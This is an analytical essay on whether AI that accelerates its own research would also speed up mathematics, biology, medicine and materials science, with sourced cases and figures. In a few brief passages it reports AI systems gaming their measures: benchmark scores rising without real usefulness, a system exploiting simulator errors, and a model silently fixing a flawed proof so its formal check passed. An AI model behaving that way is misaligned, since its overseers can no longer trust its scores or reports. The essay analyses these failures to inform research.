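Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow capabilities*, which help improve AI itself, from *broad capabilities*, which are useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms, and this loop can accelerate regardless of whether AI becomes more useful elsewhere.

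For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a stricter condition has to hold:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A > 1

Here A is software efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, C₁ is narrow capability and C₂ is broad capability. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the brackets changes when the second rises by 1 percent. The first term describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones, and the product after it describes the feedback through narrow capabilities. If their sum exceeds 1, AI research accelerates.

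The extra term at the end describes how the benefit of better algorithms to broad capabilities changes as the algorithms improve. It is zero if a 1 percent gain in efficiency always adds the same percentage to broad capabilities, and negative if the percentage added shrinks.

Suppose the other terms add up to 1.2 and the extra term is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15 percent faster, but also reduces the benefit to broad capabilities by 19 percent. As a result, broad capabilities do not explode, even though AI research keeps accelerating. They keep improving, but about 7 percent more slowly after each doubling.

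Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while other fields may lack the data that AI needs. Measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, they find little sign that the benefit of better algorithms is shrinking. But the index is weighted towards tasks that are easy to check, so it might not show a slowdown in other tasks. They also admit that dividing ability into two kinds is a strong simplification. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a better way to learn from a few examples, which would help in every field.

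### The case that data will hold AI back

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research group GovAI, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI system improving itself in isolation to score higher and higher on tests without becoming much more useful in the real world.

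Reed first argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. Developers build practice environments for them, with tasks and automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not work so slowly if skills transferred easily from one task to another. He also notes that Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

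For most jobs, he continues, the data for practice do not exist. Programmers have put enormous amounts of working code online, and the code is the work itself. What people have written about negotiating or running a company mostly describes the work without recording the steps. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning a thousand times more from each example would not help a system with work for which there are no examples.

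Reed also doesn't think AI could simulate what is missing, because it would have no way to tell whether the simulation was right. Even in programming, automatic scores can mislead. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. He also says some information, such as whether customers will buy a product, doesn't exist until people choose.

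That last point applies to markets more than to chemistry. Whether a molecule is poisonous does not depend on anyone's choices, so a good enough simulation could predict it. Chemists would still have to test some real molecules to check the simulation's accuracy.

Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would also slow the intelligence explosion, because AI research involves skills that nobody has written down, such as choosing promising experiments and coordinating dozens of projects. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, said there are too few human experts for this work and that rushing it would "just produce slop". But AI companies can record what their own researchers do and see at once where an AI system fails. They have no such access to hospitals or chemical plants, so a shortage of data is a greater threat to a technological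 acceleration than to an intelligence explosion.

### Learning from less data

In a 2026 essay, Forethought agrees that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But it doubts that the shortage would stop an intelligence explosion already under way, or keep AI out of other work for long afterwards.

The argument depends on *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gets from each example. Today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which means much better learning methods must be possible. Forethought expects AI researchers to find such a method during an intelligence explosion, by improving training, letting models learn more while they work, making better synthetic data or inventing something new.

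A training method can carry over to a new field even when the network it trained does not. The method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore expects that a method discovered on programming problems could also train a network in chemistry, using about as many examples as a chemist sees.

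Once AI surpassed the experts who now provide its training examples, it would have to make its own. It would also have to master its own inventions without the millions of tutorials and programs that explain existing ones. Forethought thinks these difficulties would slow every step by about the same proportion. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, a 50 percent delay makes them six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long. But the delay might not stay proportional. If AI's work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people understand, each step would be delayed by a larger percentage than the one before.

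After the intelligence explosion, AI would need real-world data to learn people's jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

### From simulated tasks to real ones

Forethought assumes that a method proved on digital tasks would also work where feedback is slow and incomplete. Its examples do not quite support this, because in each one the method worked in a new field that already had plenty of practice material. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but it could not learn medicine that way because nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body. Transformers learned to recognise images after people had collected very large numbers of them.

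Forethought's other example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savannah and can now do string theory. But our ancestors had to cope with incomplete information and delayed consequences, so the brain evolved to handle messy problems before people used it on tidy ones. A method developed on tidy problems in a data centre would have to carry over to messy ones.

Forethought usefully suggests measuring the transfer directly. A company could develop a learning method on code and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar accounting software or a complicated video game, and then try it on a few real tasks. This would expose a method that worked only on code. However, most digital tasks give immediate feedback and allow unlimited attempts, so even success on all of them would be weak evidence that the method works when each attempt takes months. The company would have to include some real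 experiments, and each round of improvement would then take at least as long as those experiments.

The recordings have a similar weakness, because they add up to three hundred years of experience but were gathered in four months, so they cover no case for longer than that. AI could learn from them how cancer doctors read scans and choose drugs, but not which patients were alive five years later. Old medical records could fill part of this gap for existing treatments.

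Learning a profession is also easier than extending a science. Chemists learn their subject from existing books, data and practice, so an AI that could learn from as few examples as humans do could probably become a good chemist without any new discovery. But it would often need new measurements to find out things that no chemist knows.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve when feedback is good. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a project called First Proof, and judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By May, a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). First Proof then ran a second test, limited to publicly available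 models. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the models' best work was improving, but that they also produced a lot of garbage.

OpenAI soon made much larger claims. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two more Erdős problems. Another result concerned the soficity problem in group theory. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's press release seemed to overlook two recent papers with progress on that problem, although OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit those ideas in their own paper. In September the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was that the solutions can break down. It took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more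 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't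 calculate how often the model succeeds.

On 26 October, OpenAI said it had proved three more results. The first was the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in the smallest possible space, in every dimension. The second was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, is false. The third was that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that OpenAI was keeping the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

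People still have some checking to do even when a proof is written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write that proof in Lean. Astra corrected the mistake, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have thought the original proof was sound.

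They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean code, which makes the Lean version weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. These mismatches hardly matter for training AI, since a valid Lean proof of the right statement is reliable feedback even if the accompanying paper differs from it. They matter more to mathematicians who want to understand the argument and build on it.

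### Comparing fields

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that these advances could speed up medicine and engineering. The direct effects may be small at first. Physicists already rely on Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their data, so a proof that it exists changes little for many of them. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could matter more, because it reopens the question of how quickly computers can solve some problems in computational biology, although an algorithm that is faster in theory can still be too slow to use.

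Comparisons of the same model on different tasks are more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, yet solve few complicated debugging problems. Both tasks run on computers, so a model's ability can be uneven even when no slow experiments are involved. One possible reason is that a model gets a new score after every attempt at an optimisation problem, but when debugging it may get no useful feedback until it finds the bug.

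AI also shows signs of progress on tasks that call for judgement. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

AI's skill in laboratory sciences is harder to judge because testing takes longer. OpenAI's agents did months of analysis on genes in the mouse brain, but biologists still have to test the leads the agents found. A new drug that a model proposed in 2026 could not have finished clinical trials by the end of the year. Mathematics would therefore have produced the first confirmed successes even if AI were equally good at biology, so the lack of AI-designed cures so far is only weak evidence that AI's skill in code and mathematics does not carry over.

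### What a field could do to make itself easier for AI

Standard tests would help distinguish a model's lack of ability in a science from a delay in checking its answers. First Proof used problems whose authors already knew the solutions. Chemists and doctors could similarly use finished but unpublished experiments, and ask a model to predict the results or choose the next experiment. Giving the same tests to several generations of models could show whether gains in mathematics were bringing smaller and smaller gains in chemistry, as they would if the extra term in Cunningham's condition were negative.

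Simulators are most useful where scientists know the underlying laws and have enough computing power to do the calculations. They can model a small molecule much more reliably than a whole patient. An AI system that trains against a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, so researchers would have to keep comparing the simulator with real experiments, especially on the cases the system rated most highly.

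Formal proofs have a smaller role outside mathematics. No proof can show that a drug works in people. But scientists could formalise the mathematics in their models and verify the programs that analyse their data. They would still have to check that the formal version matched what they meant.

Shared datasets could help most sciences, as a public archive of protein structures has helped biology. They would be more useful if they included failed experiments and the steps researchers took, which published papers often leave out.

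Companies may refuse to share their data even when they would all gain from sharing it. Forethought gives the example of three sandwich companies that each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would make $9. If only two sold, it would make $5, but the third could then demand $4 for the missing data. That is more than the $3 it would get from an equal split of the $9, so each company has a reason to let the others sell first. Forethought suggests that an AI company could instead train a private system for each business on its own data. More companies might agree to this, but each system would learn more slowly than one trained on everybody's data.

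## Whether reasoning can replace experiments in biology

Biologists would need much less new data if a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how cells behave from existing measurements. A technological acceleration that reached medicine would depend heavily on this ability, but an intelligence explosion would not.

### What a falling apple reveals

The boldest version of the idea comes from Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are common. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of another universe. The picture takes six weeks to arrive and contains about four million bits. Another comes every ten years, and after three of them people have a good theory of the other universe's physics.

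Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, because one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But ten bits could single out one theory among 1,024 equally likely ones, and a video has millions of bits. He thinks human scientists come nowhere near the limit.

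A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that most frames of the video would repeat what earlier ones showed. Once the AI knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it learns almost nothing from the 21st frame. The video also lacks the evidence needed to infer Newton's theory. The theory holds that apples attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

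Many theories would fit the video equally well. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began from the fact that nobody inside such a spaceship could tell its acceleration from gravity. A superintelligence might well invent his theory from the same starting point, but the video would give it no reason to prefer that theory to simpler ones. Physicists came to prefer it because of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. titotal also invites readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that includes no theory of gravity.

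titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since a theory can be under consideration without being probable. The weaker claim may be true, but a long list of possible theories is of little use to an engineer. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the second picture rules out one of the two leading theories and the third forces a major revision of the other. The humans later read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments that the aliens have done for them.

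Real scientists have faced the same difficulty. Asimov Press describes how Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein both explained why nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the "ether", the substance thought to carry light. Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink, while Einstein dropped the ether. At first their theories fitted the known results about equally well.

### Choosing better experiments

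A better reasoner could still save a great deal of laboratory work. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing each compound separately would take 1,024 dishes, but a clever researcher could find the right one with ten. She would number the compounds in binary, using ten digits for each. The first dish would get every compound whose first digit is 1, the second would get every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The bacteria would die only in the dishes containing the right compound, which would show which digits of its number are 1.

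Ten dishes is also the theoretical minimum under Yudkowsky's rule about bits. Reasoning has therefore eliminated 99 percent of the dishes, but it has not shortened the wait, because the bacteria still need a night to grow. The method also assumes that the compounds do not affect one another, which someone would have to check.

Good reasoners also notice when they are measuring the wrong thing. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr found that cholera killed more Londoners in low-lying districts and blamed the bad air there, but those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. Asimov Press points out that an AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak quite well without ever finding the cause. In 1854 John Snow compared households on the same streets that bought their water from two different companies, one of which drew it from a dirtier part of the river.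 That company's customers had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 for the other company's. Snow didn't need a laboratory, but he had to go door to door asking people where they got their water.

*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an early online discussion of Yudkowsky's claim, cites two machines as small-scale evidence for it. One was a Cornell University program that found laws of motion in measurements of moving objects. The other was Adam, a "robot scientist" that worked out what some yeast genes do. Adam did this by growing yeast and watching what happened, so it is better evidence that machines can choose experiments than that they don't need them.

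### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

The best example of AI replacing experiments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error along a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

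AlphaFold first compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures to predict the position of each atom and estimate how accurate the prediction is.

The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists founded in 1971 with seven entries. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures, nearly all of them from experiments. The usual estimate is that each cost about $100,000, so replacing them would cost around $17 billion. DeepMind trained the final network in a few weeks. Biologists had also collected the sequences and, since 1994, organised the blind tests that showed which methods worked.

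AlphaFold is therefore evidence for both sides. AI solved a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, and it now saves them a huge number of experiments. But it could do so only because scientists had spent decades building the dataset, before anyone knew AI would need it.

A better learner might have needed fewer structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open version of AlphaFold 2 called OpenFold, trained one copy on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 percent of the usual training set. That copy still did better than the first AlphaFold, from 2018, which suggests that the archive was much larger than it needed to be. However, the designers of AlphaFold 2 could experiment with the whole archive, and OpenFold still used the huge databases of protein sequences.

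AlphaFold's predictions also leave out much of what a drug designer wants to know. AlphaFold usually predicts one shape for each protein, although many proteins have to move to work. It does not show how much of a protein a cell makes, or whether blocking that protein would help a patient. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some predictions with very high confidence scores were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

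### The enzyme dispute of 2026

Newer systems are less specialised. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool, one of Anthropic's life sciences leaders, contrasts AlphaFold with AI agents that help with daily laboratory work. In September, Anthropic announced what it called a discovery by such agents.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.) describes a search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biotechnologists use constantly. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours on a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. They found over 200,000 genes for these enzymes, picked out 3,500 for closer study and then chose the best 20. One copy noticed that the DNA beside one gene repeated in units of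 about 200 letters.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The repeats resemble the ones in bacterial DNA that led to CRISPR gene editing. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the discovery Anthropic claims is the repeats and a second gene that goes with them.

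Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's scientists re-examined data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw the same thing. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that they have not shown that the supposed enzyme works as one or uses those molecules.

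Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and his group used the same 2022 data to identify the RNA molecules over a year ago. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see those conversations.

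Mestre admits he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he now finds it more plausible that the search relied more on existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin makes a similar point, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

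Outsiders cannot settle who deserves the credit, but that hardly matters to the question of whether AI can replace experiments. Both groups found a pattern in DNA that other people had sequenced, and both would need laboratory work to learn what it does. Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would also be wrong, because he was doing much more in that time than searching a database. Anthropic itself estimates that the search would take an expert weeks or months.

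### AI systems that design and run experiments

Other projects have tested AI's ideas in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an attempt to design "binders", proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside companies made and tested the designs and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets. For one target, 40 percent of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent of the designs people entered in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

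At a success rate of 3.7 percent, a team has to test 80 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, compared with six at a success rate of 40 percent. This would make testing much cheaper, but Anthropic says that a round of laboratory tests still takes weeks. The comparison may overstate Claude's advantage, since the people in the earlier competition did not have the newest tools. Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, thinks a general model like Claude has to work together with specialist protein models and automated laboratories. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells laboratory tests.

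Some laboratory delays come from paperwork or analysis rather than experiments. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude took less than 25 minutes to analyse a chemical sample's raw measurements and write a report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that a chemist would need up to an hour, yet the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement. The sample was probably in a queue for most of that time, and AI could remove such waits without any advance in biology.

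Whole genomes are harder to design than single proteins because many parts have to work together. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design new versions of ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has only 11 genes. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Some of these infected bacteria at least as well as the natural virus, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*. The other designs had also looked good by the model's criteria, and only laboratory tests could show which ones worked.

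OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with automated laboratories, used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make a protein using a mixture of molecules taken from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. The system tried over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the project had cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

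This is a closed loop of reasoning and experiment, but the task was unusually well suited to one. The reactions finish within hours, robots can run hundreds on one plate, and the result is a single number. OpenAI tested only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load materials. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots "aren't really close" to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost without thinking.

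### From a molecule to a medicine

Drug development shows how much could be gained by speeding up design alone. The figures below come from "How to improve R&D productivity", a 2010 analysis of the industry by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly. The figures exclude the basic research that identifies a target in the body.

| Stage | Typical time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 80% |
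| Choose the most promising | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Improve them | 2 years | 85% |
| Test safety in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3: confirmation in many patients | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years, including 4.5 to design the molecule. If AI did the design instantly, nine years would remain, so the process could go at most 1.5 times as fast. About 12 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. A 2021 report from BIO, an industry association, puts that figure at about 8 and the time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years.

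Fewer failures would help much more. If phase 2 trials succeeded twice as often, 23 drugs in 100 would reach patients instead of 12. If every drug succeeded, the same number of trials would produce about five times as many medicines. Mukunda, in his column for The Korea Times, concedes that intelligence might improve the success rate but says it cannot get around the years that living systems take to respond. He is right about any single trial, but a higher success rate can also save time. If a company had to test drugs for a disease one after another until one passed phase 2, it would take 15.5 years on average, based on the figures in the table. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would reduce that to less than eight.

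Some evidence suggests that AI reduces failures, at least in early trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, but ten drugs are far too few to draw a conclusion from. This pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules with suitable drug properties but not at predicting which targets matter in a disease. About half of all failures in phases 2 and 3 happen because the drug doesn't work well enough.

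Which AI-designed drug has gone furthest depends on how strictly one defines the term. Zasocitinib, for psoriasis, succeeded in two phase 3 trials in 2025, but its designers relied largely on physics simulations and made the important choices themselves. Rentosertib, for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, meets a stricter definition because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The company says the two steps together took about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The results appeared in June 2025, over four years after Insilico had chosen the molecule. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

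No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US FDA by August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company's blog. Anthropic has started its own drug programme for neglected diseases, but R&D World notes that the company has not said what it would do with any promising candidates.

Clinical trials can go much faster when people want them to. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised it 11 months later, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. Biologists had spent years studying similar viruses, which helped Moderna design the vaccine quickly. The trial was fast because governments paid for stages to overlap and because so many people were catching the disease. Alzheimer's progresses too slowly for a trial to produce an answer in 11 months, however much governments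 spent.

### What biology would have to supply

To shorten the later stages, AI would need to predict better what a drug does in a person. Biologists would have to supply many of the measurements those predictions require. For example, the usual way to read which genes are active in a cell destroys the cell, so researchers can't use it to measure the same cell before and after treatment. Data from an instrument that could follow living cells in similar detail would improve a model more than many extra measurements of destroyed cells. Biologists know which measurements they want, and AI might help design the instruments, but someone has to build them and show that they work.

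Larger datasets would help too. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, records how 100 million cancer cells responded to about 1,100 drugs. It contains far more data than the Protein Data Bank but covers a smaller part of the problem, because a protein usually has one main shape, whereas a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose, the time and the cell's neighbours. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million possible pairs, so no laboratory can test every combination.

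Researchers can model organs with living cells as well as with software. In 2022 the company Emulate tested 27 drugs on small chips lined with living human liver cells. The chips identified 87 percent of those known to harm people's livers and flagged no safe drugs as harmful. If regulators trusted such chips, companies could drop some dangerous drugs before giving them to anyone, and skip some animal tests. In 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for certain antibody drugs. The FDA will need evidence from other laboratories first, since Emulate sells the chips.

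Clinical trials could become more efficient. Testing five drugs in separate trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo, takes 1,000 patients, but only 600 are needed if the drugs share one placebo group. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial used a design of this kind and showed within about 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives in severe COVID-19. More effective drugs would also need smaller trials, because doubling the size of a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it by about three quarters. Safety testing is harder to speed up. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people.

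Regulators can also accept an early sign, such as a blood test result, instead of waiting years for the final outcome. This has worked well for HIV drugs, because the amount of virus in the blood predicts a patient's prospects well. But in the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent deaths. In a large later trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on the placebo. A more intelligent doctor might have been more suspicious, but could not have known the result without the trial.

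### How good virtual cells are

If AI could simulate cells accurately, it could do many of these tests on a computer. One way would be to simulate every atom, since the physics is well understood. A human cell has about 10^14 atoms, and such simulations advance in steps of about 2 × 10^-15 seconds, so simulating one day of a cell's life would take about 4 × 10^19 steps. If each atom needed only 100 operations per step, today's chips would use several hundred times as much energy as the world consumes in a year. Chips near the physical limits discussed earlier would use far less, but biologists would still have to specify where all the molecules were at the start.

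Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict how cells respond, without simulating the atoms. These "virtual cells" have been disappointing so far. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the way cells change when scientists switch genes on or off. For pairs of genes, none of the models did better than simply adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. The Arc Institute reported the same year that its newer model, State, beat simple methods when it had enough data, which suggests that larger datasets may help.

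Protein prediction also looked poor for decades before it suddenly became good, so these results are a weak guide to what virtual cells could do in ten years, though a better one to what AI can do with present data. Simulation will probably replace experiments first in early screening, where a model only has to pick the few thousand of the 200 million gene pairs worth testing, and a laboratory can correct the model's mistakes within weeks. Replacing a phase 2 trial would require a model of a whole patient, including the immune system and any other diseases and medicines. Biologists have no archive of patient measurements nearly as complete as their archive of proteins.

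## Whether AI can speed up the discovery and making of materials

A computer can often estimate a crystal's properties from the laws of physics, because a crystal is a small group of atoms repeated over and over. This gives materials scientists an advantage over biologists. If AI could quickly turn such calculations into usable materials, it might produce better batteries, solar cells and alloys, which would be part of a technological acceleration. It might also produce better materials for chips, which could keep an intelligence explosion going after the easy software improvements had run out.

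### From a calculation to a product

A new material usually goes through five steps before anyone can buy it, and only the first is almost entirely computation.

| Step | What people do | Where computers can help |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Choose a compound that should be stable and useful | Almost all of the work |
| Make | Mix and heat the ingredients | Suggesting a recipe |
| Measure | Find out what formed and how well it performs | Interpreting the results |
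| Scale up | Go from a few grams to reliable mass production | Simulating and adjusting the process |
| Qualify | Show customers that the product is safe and lasts | Predicting its lifetime from early tests |

To predict whether a compound is stable, researchers calculate its energy using density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations for its electrons. They compare that energy with the energy of every other set of compounds the same atoms could form. If no other set has lower energy, the compound should not break down.

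Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, compare an easy prediction of stability with a hard one. Making barium titanate from barium oxide and titanium dioxide releases 262 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Calculated energies are typically wrong by tens of meV, so barium titanate is almost certainly more stable than the two oxides. But making a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur from two simpler sulphides releases only 6 meV per atom, so the prediction that the compound is stable could easily be wrong.

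In the second example, Pires and colleagues tested Claude by giving it access to their database of calculated crystals and asking for a cheap, non-toxic solar cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell. Claude rejected the strontium–tin compound because so little energy held it together, and chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. The search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds, but a laboratory often needs weeks to check whether a proposed recipe works. Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist at Berkeley, told Popular Science that his team sometimes makes a new compound in two weeks and sometimes has nothing after six months.

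### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its neural network GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that should be stable (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*). Researchers trained GNoME using the Materials Project, a database of calculated material properties built over more than a decade, according to Berkeley Lab.

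On the same day, Ceder's team described the A-Lab, an early self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

For each target, the A-Lab's software first proposed up to five recipes based on published ones for similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other software used the X-ray pattern to work out what had formed. If less than half of the product was the target, an algorithm proposed another recipe to avoid what had gone wrong.

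At that pace, one A-Lab would need about 300 years to attempt all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. Three hundred A-Labs could attempt them in about a year, because no attempt depends on another. The number of predictions is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, if enough of them are good.

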